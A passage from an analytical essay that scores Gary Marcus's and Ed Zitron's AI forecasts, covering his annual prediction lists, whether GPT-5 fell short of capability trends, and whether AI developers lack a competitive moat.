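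| High | Under 10% of workforce replaced | AI assisted about 2% of work hours, in a 2025 estimate that Taylor cites | True | Little |
| High | Three predictions about o3 | o3 amazed people in December 2024 and was strongest in fields like math | True | Little |
| Medium | No technical moat; US, China and Europe converge | Chinese developers came close, but European ones did not | Partly true | Yes |
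| Medium | Few adopt o3, because of its price | Few consumers used it daily, but OpenAI cut the price by 80% in June | Partly true | Yes |
| Medium | Production use stays tentative | "Tentative" has no threshold | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| Medium | Valuations may start to fall | Fortune found them still soaring on 1 December | False | Yes |
| Medium | Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still gets physics wrong | OpenAI admitted many mistakes when it launched Sora 2 in September | True | Little |
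| Medium | Neurosymbolic AI much more prominent | "Starting to rise", as Marcus put it in December | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| Low | Large cyberattack with AI as a cause | Anthropic disclosed AI-run espionage in November, but no major damage | Partly true | Yes |
| Low | No "GPT-5 level" leap | GPT-5 disappointed many people in August, but by December the best models were far ahead of GPT-4 | Partly true | Yes |

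Marcus has long recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods. His prediction about their prominence cannot be scored because he did not say how to measure it. Even by his own account in December, the approach had only started to gain prominence.

### How many could have failed?

Nine of the 17 high-confidence predictions use the word "continue" in their main claim. Marcus predicted in three separate items that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt generative AI", though these are close to a single observation. In seven more, he predicted that something that had not happened by the end of 2024, such as the arrival of a household robot as capable as Rosie, would still not have happened a year later. The remaining item, about o3, is the only high-confidence one that was not a status quo forecast.

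Only three of the 17 faced serious disagreement: AGI, the Brundage tasks and agents. Marcus got all three right, and that is a better argument for his judgment than the sixteen he claimed. For the hallucinations item to fail, developers would have had to eliminate a problem that affected every language model on the market. Marcus could have made it informative by choosing a test and a number:

> Every language model released by 31 December 2025 will give false answers to at least 10% of the questions on a named factual test.

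A reader made the same point by rewriting the list as if Marcus were an AI enthusiast, barely changing the facts. In this version, a single system could solve "up to 4" of the Brundage tasks, chipmakers would do well, driverless cars would operate in several cities, and AI could replace as much as 5% or even 10% of the workforce. An optimist or a pessimist could have published these predictions and claimed success, because most of them set a limit far from the likely outcome.

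A list of riskier predictions can be more informative even if fewer of them come true. *State of AI*, an annual report on the industry, makes ten predictions each year. According to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, about five of the latest ten came true. The ten included predictions whose outcomes were not obvious in advance. The report was right that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by AI, but wrong that a video game built around generative AI would become a breakout hit.

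### The Metaculus questions

Marcus announced that Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, was setting up a page for his list. The page, *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, had 12 questions. It had one follower by October 2025.

Too few people took part in the series for it to show much about what informed people expected. In January 2025 nobody had made a forecast on Metaculus' *Will profits from AI models continue to be modest?* or *Will AI copyright lawsuits continue in 2025?* Three people had contributed to Metaculus' *Will less than 10% of the global workforce be replaced by AI* (2025), and they put the chance at 99.9%. Three forecasters are too few to serve as a benchmark, however the question resolved. Metaculus scheduled that question and the one on cyberattacks to resolve on 2 January 2026.

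The wording of the Metaculus questions would also have caused trouble. Anyone resolving the profits question had to decide what "modest" meant, just as Marcus's readers did. Metaculus asked whether AI would replace "many" radiologists, while Marcus had predicted it would replace "few if any". If AI had replaced a few hundred, the Metaculus question could have resolved No even though Marcus was wrong.

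### Turning confidence into a Brier score

Since Marcus gave no percentages, suppose that "high confidence" means 90%, and accept his own count. Sixteen correct predictions score 0.01 each and the miss scores 0.81:

(16 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 17 = 0.97 / 17 ≈ 0.057

That looks excellent compared with 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Counting "high" as 80% gives a score of 0.075, and counting it as 99% gives 0.058, so the choice of percentage makes little difference here.

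Imagine a forecaster who knows nothing about AI and always gives a 90% chance that things will stay as they are. This forecaster agrees with Marcus on the 16 status quo items and skips the one about o3. If Marcus's unnamed miss is among the 16, the forecaster gets 15 right and scores (15 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 16 = 0.06. If the miss was the o3 item, the forecaster gets all 16 right and scores 0.01. Marcus's score of 0.057 is not meaningfully better than the forecaster's in either case.

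His own count also depends on how he scored partly true predictions, which the total doesn't show. The next table uses the verdicts above and leaves out the two medium-confidence items that cannot be scored. It gives the results with every partly true item counted as right, then with every one counted as wrong.

| Group | Assumed probability | Score if partly true counts as right | Score if partly true counts as wrong |
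|---|---|---|---|
| High (17 items) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| High | 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| High | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| Medium (4 items) | 60% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Low (2 items) | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Low | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Low | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

In the medium group, Marcus does either slightly better or much worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, depending on how we treat two ambiguous items. Either way, the forecaster who expects no change does better than Marcus, because valuations did not start to fall. At 70% confidence, that forecaster would score 0.09 or 0.29, against Marcus's 0.19 or 0.39.

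The low-confidence group gives the oddest results. If "low" means 20%, Marcus was saying that a big AI cyberattack probably wouldn't happen, and he would score very badly if one did. Yet most readers would give him credit for raising the possibility. His phrase "We may well see" sounds more like 40% or 50% than 20%.

### The list for 2026

Marcus's next list was shorter. He introduced it as "six or seven predictions" and gave no levels of confidence. It included more forecasts of change, such as an escalating backlash against generative AI and more work on alternatives to language models. He also predicted that the list would be less accurate than the previous year's, because the field had become more open-minded and so harder to forecast.

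In early December 2026 the year still has a few weeks to run, so these assessments are provisional:

- No AGI in 2026 or 2027. This still stands, and half of it has another year to go. Marcus doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but it has become a bolder forecast than he expected. By the summer, as Planned Obsolescence recounts, AI was proving theorems by the dozen.
- Humanoid robots for the home will be "all demo and very little product". This looks likely to hold. A number of robots at work in private homes would have made it easy to check.
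- AI will be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. This is true on a loose reading, but it was an easy call, since AI investors had already committed over $100 million to a political group for those elections by August 2025.
- Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI because of the backlash. This cannot be scored, as it has neither a deadline nor a firm claim. Marcus made a related forecast for a *Politico* feature on unlikely events that could shape 2026. As Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* relays it, Trump's bet on AI could come back to haunt him as the public turned against the technology.

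Marcus also names 2025 as the year of the peak bubble. This raises a separate problem, because the timing of a peak can be confirmed only in hindsight.

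## Scoring the forecast that GPT-5 would disappoint

Marcus's reputation as a forecaster comes more from his forecast about GPT-5 than from either of his lists. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of rumors, and many users were disappointed. Within days, even some of Marcus's regular opponents wrote online that he had been right, and several large news outlets agreed.

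The forecast that GPT-5 would disappoint can mean three things: that it would be worse than people expected, that it would be worse than the existing trend in AI implied, or that it would show that progress was stalling. GPT-5 fell short of expectations, but it was very close to the trend, and AI has since improved at least as fast as before. The table lists scores for these claims and for related forecasts about scaling (making models bigger).

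| Forecast | When Marcus or others made it | Verdict at 31 December 2025 | Disputed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | March 2022 | False | Yes |
| Returns from pure scaling will shrink | March 2022 | Partly true | Yes |
| Pure scaling will not produce AGI | March 2022 | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| GPT-5 will fall short of expectations | March 2024 and, less directly, January 2025 | True | Yes |
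| GPT-5 will be "a lot better than GPT-4" | July 2025 | True | Little |
| OpenAI will save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable | Before the launch | False | Little |
| GPT-5 will fall short of the trend | Implied by the 2022 argument | False | Yes |
| AI progress will stall after GPT-5 | August 2025, mostly by journalists | False | Yes |

### What Marcus wrote before the launch

Marcus set out the underlying argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, is the method behind all of today's language models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that these models improved predictably with more data and computing power. Marcus objected that the researchers had measured how well a model predicts words, which he thought was very different from understanding them. He also argued that these "scaling laws" were only observations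 and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. "We may already be running into scaling limits", he wrote, citing research in which models bigger than GPT-3 had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so the claim in the essay's title was false. In *Two years later*, his 2024 review of the essay, Marcus conceded that scaling had "undeniably helped" but said that it had not solved the problems he listed. By early 2025 he described the key claim as being that pure scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is much easier to defend, but it cannot be scored because it has no deadline. Altman and other executives had ridiculed the essay, but most academic AI researchers in a later survey shared Marcus's doubt about scaling.

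Marcus's forecasts about GPT-5 were less definite than people remember. His March 2024 tweet mentioned a "disappointing GPT-5", but only for that year. In January 2025, he wrote in *Review of past predictions*, with low confidence, that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model that year, by which he meant a "huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". He didn't say how to measure that consensus, and Metaculus kept "as judged by community" in its version of the question. The January forecast covered every model released in 2025, so it was only partly true even though GPT-5 disappointed people.

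In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, from February 2025, Marcus (2025) expected that giving reasoning models more computing time per answer would help for a while on some kinds of problem. But he noticed that developers kept presenting results in math and coding, where they can check answers automatically and so generate unlimited reliable training data. He doubted that the method would work as well on open-ended problems.

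About two weeks before the launch, Marcus published his most detailed forecast, *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and predicted that the model would "totally eclipse GPT-4", then made seven darker predictions. At the end, he disclosed that he had copied almost the whole text from a Christmas 2022 post and replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5".

Four of the seven predictions were true: GPT-5 still made stupid errors, still reasoned unreliably in long and complex scenarios, was not AGI, and did not reliably follow human values. These predicted that the status quo would continue, and a result that fits two theories equally well is weak evidence for either. Two were partly true. Marcus expected hallucinations to be "common", but they had become much rarer. He also predicted that nobody would be able to connect GPT-5 to a database or another program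 and get predictable results. Developers were doing this routinely by 2025, though agents still misread what users wanted. The last prediction, about how historians would see language models in 2043, cannot be scored.

Zitron's forecasts about OpenAI mostly concern its money, so the argument over GPT-5 has centered on Marcus.

### The launch

OpenAI encouraged high expectations. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Shortly before the launch he posted a still from a Star Wars film, which got almost six million views. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) to a college student, and GPT-5 to a "legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

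GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and a program called a router chose between them for each question. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router failed immediately. OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that over 4,000 people signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored older models for paying users, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the release.

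Some of these complaints had little to do with how capable GPT-5 was. A broken router can give users the weaker model's answer to a hard question, and people who missed GPT-4o may just have liked its manner. But users also found plenty of real mistakes. Marcus reported in *GPT-5* on 9 August that the model still broke the rules of chess, and that readers of a technology forum had found faults in the Bernoulli-effect demonstration it had coded live at the launch. He called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", but also wrote that it was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his questions correctly.

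In the same essay, Marcus explained the mistakes with an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks do badly on cases unlike those in their training data, however much data they have. He thought a new study from Arizona State University had shown that this was still true of "even the latest, greatest models". But the researchers had trained very small models from scratch, so the study is weak evidence about GPT-5.

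The press mostly took Marcus's side. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025), a *Fortune* article published the same month, described a backlash "validating" what Marcus had been saying for years. Newport, a computer scientist, wrote in the *New Yorker* that critics like Marcus seemed "increasingly moderate". In *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, Marcus collected more examples from CNN and the *Wall Street Journal* and wrote that he had rarely seen such a swift double reversal of fortune.

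The case that GPT-5 fell short of expectations is strong. On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted an AI researcher who called the model a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting" but accepted that it would be better than earlier models. Polymarket bettors cut OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% in an hour. They were betting on whether OpenAI would beat its rivals, so the drop is better evidence of surprise than of GPT-5's quality.

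Marcus deserves credit for this forecast, since Altman and many users expected far more than they got. But Marcus was surprised too. He had promised that the model would blow people's minds, and after the launch he admitted that his worst mistake was thinking OpenAI would save the name for "something truly remarkable".

### Was GPT-5 behind the trend?

After the launch, Marcus wrote that people had seen GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3, whereas GPT-5 was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month (Grok 4)". The comparison is unfair because GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, but GPT-5 came out only four weeks after xAI's Grok 4. Almost any model will look like a small step next to its best competitor from the previous month. OpenAI had also released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its customers already had much of the improvement before GPT-5 launched. Obsolete's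 *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* calls the story that AI had hit a wall "a potent example of expectations shaping reality".

A better comparison uses the same measure for every model and allows for the time between them. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gives models a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original estimates, which were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, so the trend implied:

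94 × 2^(113/196) ≈ 140 minutes

GPT-5 was two minutes below the trend. In January 2026 METR added more long tasks and raised its estimates to 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5. It also found a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. Growth at that rate from o3's new estimate implies 220 minutes for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was again only slightly below the trend.

The close agreement is partly luck, because METR's original range for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The best evidence of a shortfall comes from the trend among models released since 2024, which is even faster. GPT-5 was a little over a quarter below that trend, but this is still well within the margin of error.

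The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a similar result. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Projecting that rate to August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, gives 149 starting from o1-mini, one of those first models, and 151 starting from o3. GPT-5 scored 150.

| Model | Release | Time horizon in minutes, original | Time horizon in minutes, revised | Epoch index |
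|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 4 | 126 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 147 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | Not revised | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 150 |

Epoch AI also used METR's original estimates to compare the two generations. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gain was smaller but took 29 months instead of 34, so the horizon doubled slightly faster, about every 6.2 months compared with 6.6 before GPT-4. Epoch found large gains on other tests too, though it chose tests on which the earlier model had struggled, and those leave the most room for improvement.

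Marcus's July forecast that GPT-5 would be a lot better than GPT-4 was therefore more accurate than his August verdict that it was "not that different from anything that came before".

Some individual tests do support his verdict. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford noted that the model did about as well as its Google and xAI rivals on a set of PhD-level science questions and failed to beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, GPT-5 improved in line with the trend. These results count against the idea that OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else, but they are compatible with steady progress across the industry.

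Hallucinations fell sharply in OpenAI's own tests, which used questions typical of ChatGPT users, with web search turned on. GPT-5's reasoning model gave answers containing a major factual error 78% less often than o3, and its fast model did so 44% less often than GPT-4o. These results are consistent with Marcus's forecast that hallucinations would continue, but they are hard to reconcile with his claim that GPT-5 "still fails in all the same qualitative ways", unless he meant only the kinds of errors and not how often they occur.

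Marcus also raised a good objection to METR's kind of evidence, citing METR's own finding that models do much better on coding tests than in real work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accepts this. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result. A horizon of 138 minutes therefore doesn't mean GPT-5 could do two hours of an experienced programmer's job. The same problem affects the estimates for GPT-4 and o3, however, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the rate of improvement.

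### A smaller training run

Marcus thought GPT-5's performance should make it "enormously clear" that pure scaling was not the way to AGI. GPT-5 was a poor test of that, because OpenAI had probably not scaled it up. Each earlier generation of GPT was trained with roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before, and Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations to continue the pattern. GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained with less computing power than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

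Epoch's explanation depends on the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers improve how it behaves, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems that have checkable answers. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training, but then they found ways to get far more out of post-training. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

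OpenAI was also in a hurry, since competitors were catching up and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Applying the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than the company could spare. So it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch thinks the total cost of developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

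We therefore can't infer from a disappointing GPT-5 how good a model with 100 times GPT-4's computing power would have been. But OpenAI's decision not to build one is evidence for a weaker version of Marcus's argument. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. On Epoch's index, GPT-4.5 scored 138, higher than any earlier model that did not use reasoning, but o1 had scored 143 two months before. Making the model bigger improved it, but post-training was a better use of the money.

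The forecast that returns from pure scaling would shrink is partly true. Developers turned to other methods because those produced larger gains, but nobody showed that the scaling laws had stopped holding. In his year-end review Marcus relied on opinion, writing that "many would agree" the industry had reached diminishing returns. Informed people disputed the forecast in 2022, so the part that came true deserves credit.

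### After GPT-5

The launch also persuaded some journalists that AI as a whole was leveling off. In the *Futurism* article *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins wrote that progress was "slowing down to a crawl". Newport, more cautiously, asked what would happen if AI never got much better. Marcus expected "real progress on some dimensions" while models stayed stuck on others, and he thought systems built on different principles would eventually take over.

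By the end of 2025, the idea of a general slowdown had proved wrong. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155 in December. GPT-5.2 Pro's score was five points above GPT-5's after four months, a pace of about 15 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November, and described it as an on-trend improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed within days, with a horizon about twice as long as GPT-5's by METR's original estimates and one and a half times as long by its revised ones.

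Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. It dated the acceleration to April 2024, around the time developers started concentrating on reasoning. Journalists therefore announced a slowdown in August 2025 after more than a year of unusually fast progress.

In his launch essay, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay ahead "for more than a couple months". On Epoch's index, no other company's model passed it until Gemini 3 Pro came out, 103 days after GPT-5's launch. On the harder version of ARC-AGI, Grok 4 was ahead from the start. The forecast was partly true, and even on Epoch's index it missed by only about six weeks.

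Evidence from 2026 makes the reading of GPT-5 as a plateau look much worse, though it doesn't affect these verdicts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 on Epoch's index in June, about what the best score would have been if it had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5. Math results improved especially fast. Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Fable 5 solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. METR had to warn in May that its tasks were too short to reliably estimate time horizons above 16 hours.

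Marcus could fairly say that this isn't pure scaling, since progress sped up when developers turned to reasoning models. But it is still deep learning, and he wrote in his essay that deep learning was hitting a wall in 2022.

### Tools and symbols

Marcus responds to the evidence of rapid progress by arguing that recent gains came from the reasoning steps and tools that developers have added to language models, and only slightly from making the models bigger. You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus* quotes him saying that such systems "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", the hybrid approach he prefers.

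If this is right, it supports his narrower claim that developers would need more than scaling, but not his forecast of a stall, since AI that improves in an unexpected way is still improving. In the text he published in 2022 and reused in July 2025, he predicted that within a decade, "maybe much less", developers would move from pure scaling to combining language models with a wide range of other techniques. Much of that has happened. Today's agents run programs, search the web and use proof checkers, which are symbolic software in the ordinary sense.

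Tools can't account for most of the improvement, however. METR gives every model it tests a set of tools. GPT-4 managed tasks of about five minutes with them, and GPT-5 managed tasks of more than two hours. Epoch likewise ran Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 on FrontierMath with the same standard setup. The biggest change was in the neural network, which had become far better at deciding what to do with the tools.

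Reasoning models are also very different from what Marcus asked for. He wanted "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and models of the world "at their very core". A reasoning model is a neural network that has learned, mostly by trial and error, to write out its intermediate steps. Developers built these models by scaling post-training, which by one estimate that Epoch cites was growing tenfold every four months in 2025. If reasoning models count as neurosymbolic, so would almost any successful language model, and no result could have counted against the prediction.

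Marcus's February 2025 observation about math and coding has held up better. METR's tasks are mostly programming and FrontierMath is entirely math, so much of the best evidence for fast progress comes from the fields where he expected reasoning models to do well. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but models there started from different levels, and they still perform worse on work that can't be scored automatically.

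## Scoring the forecast that no AI company would have a moat

Marcus and Zitron both argued that AI companies had no moat, meaning that little would stop competitors from taking their customers. On this view, rival models would become about equally good, prices would collapse, and companies would make little money selling models. By the end of 2025, the best models were close in quality, older capabilities had become very cheap, and the developers were still losing money. But no newcomer had displaced the leading companies, and OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled in a year.

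The table splits the forecast into four claims. The claim about money has two verdicts because Marcus wrote mainly about profits, while Zitron also made a revenue forecast.

| Claim | Verdict at 31 December 2025 | Disputed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence: competitors catch up with OpenAI's models | True | Little |
| Price: price wars make models much cheaper | True | Little |
| Market position: nobody keeps an advantage | Partly true | Yes |
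| Money: profits stay thin | True | Little |
| Money: price competition hampers OpenAI's revenue growth | False | Yes |

### Where the forecast came from

The idea started inside the industry, with a Google memo that leaked in May 2023. According to Dickson (2024) in *OpenAI's moat*, the memo's main point was that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat and that open-source models would eventually win. Marcus cited the memo that November and added that Musk's company had replicated much of OpenAI's work in a few months.

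Two months later, Marcus (2024) set out the whole argument in *OpenAI’s Got 9.9 Problems, and Twitch Ain’t One*. He said the methods for building language models were widely known, Google and Meta were catching up, and dozens of startups were trying to. He wrote that models "may quickly become commodities", meaning products so alike that buyers take the cheapest. He expected price wars and profits that would be "elusive, or modest at best".

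In July 2024 Meta released a model that did about as well as GPT-4 on many tests, and let anyone download it free. Marcus said that language models had become "exactly the commodity I predicted", and that OpenAI had no moat beyond its brand. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published the same month, Zitron also called the models heavily commoditized, and hypothesized that "a race to the bottom" would "significantly hamper OpenAI's ability to expand revenue". He thought OpenAI needed more than $10 billion a year to survive, and would have to replace "entire chunks of the labor force" to get there.

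Many AI enthusiasts also expected models to converge and prices to fall, so Marcus and Zitron deserve only modest credit for that part of the forecast. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expected in 2024 that GPT-4's abilities would soon be available to anyone who could rent a server. The technology blogger John Gruber, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced that December, compared OpenAI to Netscape, the early browser company, and saw "no technical moat in this field". Skeptics and enthusiasts disagreed about what would follow for the companies, and investors were betting heavily that OpenAI would keep growing.

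### Convergence

OpenAI's competitors needed about a year to match GPT-4 after its release in March 2023. By the end of 2025, the leaders were much closer. On Epoch AI's index, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within five points of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate.

The main event of the year was the release of R1 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on 20 January 2025. R1 was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and programming tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the amount of output that cost $60 from OpenAI. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Marcus (2025) wrote that nobody should be surprised if the valuations of some AI companies dropped "precipitously".

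R1 closed the gap only temporarily. OpenAI released o3 in April, and Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The strongest open-weight models of late 2025 were Chinese, so customers who insisted on a free model were usually some months behind. Meta, whose free models had led Marcus to suggest that OpenAI "may well be Zuck'd", fell further behind when its next generation disappointed developers in April 2025.

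The convergence claim is still true on its most natural reading. Marcus predicted "broadly similar" models rather than identical ones, and the lead OpenAI could once hold for a year had shrunk to a few months.

### Price

Developers who build on a language model pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When GPT-4 came out, a million tokens cost $37.50, assuming three input tokens for every output token. By the end of 2024, less than two years later, OpenAI was charging 88% less ($4.38) for the same mix on GPT-4o, a better model.

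The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen even faster, because customers can switch to any cheaper model that does the job. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. These estimates probably overstate the savings for real work, since a small model can match a big one on a test and still do worse on other tasks, but even a 9-fold yearly decline is very fast.

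The best models did not follow this pattern. Anthropic charged the same price for every version of Claude Sonnet, its mid-sized model, from March 2024 to the end of 2025. In December 2025 OpenAI charged 40% more for GPT-5.2 than for the model it replaced. ChatGPT Plus had cost $20 a month since early 2023, and in December 2024 OpenAI added a $200 tier. Reasoning models also write many more tokens per answer, so a customer's bill could rise even when the price of a token fell. Some top models did get cheaper, including Claude Opus, whose price Anthropic cut by two-thirds with the release of version 4.5, but a new model typically cost about as much as the last one and did more.

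So companies mostly cut prices on abilities that had been impressive a year or two earlier. Marcus's forecast was still true, because he had predicted price wars without claiming that every model would get cheaper. Zitron's example of the race to the bottom was wrong, however. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude Haiku had already beaten GPT-4o mini on price, but OpenAI charged $0.15 per million input tokens and Anthropic charged $0.25.

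### Market position

OpenAI lost a lot of ground with businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimates how companies divide their spending on access to language models:

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Everyone else | 31% | 12% |

Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its figures need some caution, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) also describes Anthropic as having cornered the corporate market with its coding tools.

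Consumers were more loyal. According to the web analytics firm Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from about 87% to 68% during 2025, while Google's Gemini rose from about 5% to 18%. But the market was growing very quickly, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 300 million to more than 800 million between December 2024 and October 2025. Gemini also grew faster than Google had planned, reaching 750 million users by the end of the year, according to Luu.

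These shifts show that customers could switch, as Marcus had claimed, but they switched mainly among companies that were already prominent. Habryka made this point in scoring 2024, when he marked down the "very little moat" prediction slightly because the main competitors had not been changing. A year later the point was stronger. Menlo estimates that the combined share of business spending going to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% to 88%. If models had become interchangeable, the cheap and free ones should have taken share from the leaders, but they lost more than half of their own.

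DeepSeek's R1 was close to an ideal test of this forecast. It was about as good as OpenAI's best public model, cost less than a twentieth as much, and got huge free publicity. By December DeepSeek had about 4% of chatbot traffic, and Menlo estimated that all Chinese open-weight models together had around 1% of business use. Some companies avoided DeepSeek because they didn't want to depend on a Chinese supplier, so R1 was not a pure test of price. But xAI, which didn't have that handicap, released Grok 4 in July 2025, briefly had one of the best models in the world, and ended the year with about 3% of chatbot traffic.

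A more precise forecast would have had to choose between two different ideas of what a moat protects:

> On 31 December 2025, the company with the largest share of business spending on language models will not be OpenAI.

> On that date, companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta will together have at least 25% of that spending.

By Menlo's figures, the claim that nobody would keep an advantage is partly true. No single company was safe from the others, but as a group they were fairly safe from everyone else, largely because keeping up costs billions of dollars a year.

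### Revenue and losses

Zitron (2026), one of OpenAI's harshest critics, published the best figures on the company in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They come from its audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue rose 253%, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. In 2024 Zitron had written that growth of "hundreds of percent each year" was possible but "very, very unlikely".

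Zitron's forecast about revenue is false. Two months after his essay, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was projecting $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, and the company beat that projection by more than a tenth. The projection is a fairer benchmark than the one Zitron could propose in reply, which is how much faster OpenAI would have grown without a race to the bottom. Almost any company would sell more without competitors, so the forecast could hardly fail by that standard.

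The accounts also show that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to provide its service, rose from 28% to 43%. Its operating loss, which also counts research, marketing and administration, grew from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion.

Anthropic grew faster from a smaller base. Its revenue rose 12-fold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). It reported a loss of $42 billion, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. Its operating loss was just over $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In January 2026 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025, up from minus 94% in 2024.

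Nobody was making a profit from developing these models, except perhaps Google, which does not publish separate figures for them. Marcus correctly forecast that profits would stay thin, but few people had disputed this, as with the predictions in his annual lists.

### How prices can collapse while revenue multiplies

A company whose price falls to a tenth needs to sell more than ten times as much to increase its revenue. AI companies had a second source of growth, since each new model could do work that no earlier model could.

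Suppose a developer starts with one model. A year later, a model of the same quality sells for a tenth of the price, and customers use it 20 times as much. The developer has also released a better model at the old price. The figures below are invented, but they are roughly proportional to those in OpenAI's accounts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the original quality | 1 trillion tokens at $10 per million = $10 million | 20 trillion tokens at $1 per million = $20 million |
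| Sales of the better model | None | 3 trillion tokens at $10 per million = $30 million |
| Total revenue | $10 million | $50 million |
| Cost of running the models | $7 million | $28 million |
| Gross margin | 30% | 44% |
| Research and other spending | $20 million | $70 million |
| Operating loss | $17 million | $48 million |

By the second year, the price of a model of the original quality has fallen by 90% and the average price per token by 78%, but revenue is five times as high. Most of that revenue comes from a model that did not exist in the first year. The gross margin has improved because the developer found cheaper ways to run its older model. The loss has still nearly tripled, because the developer spent even more on research than it gained from selling models.

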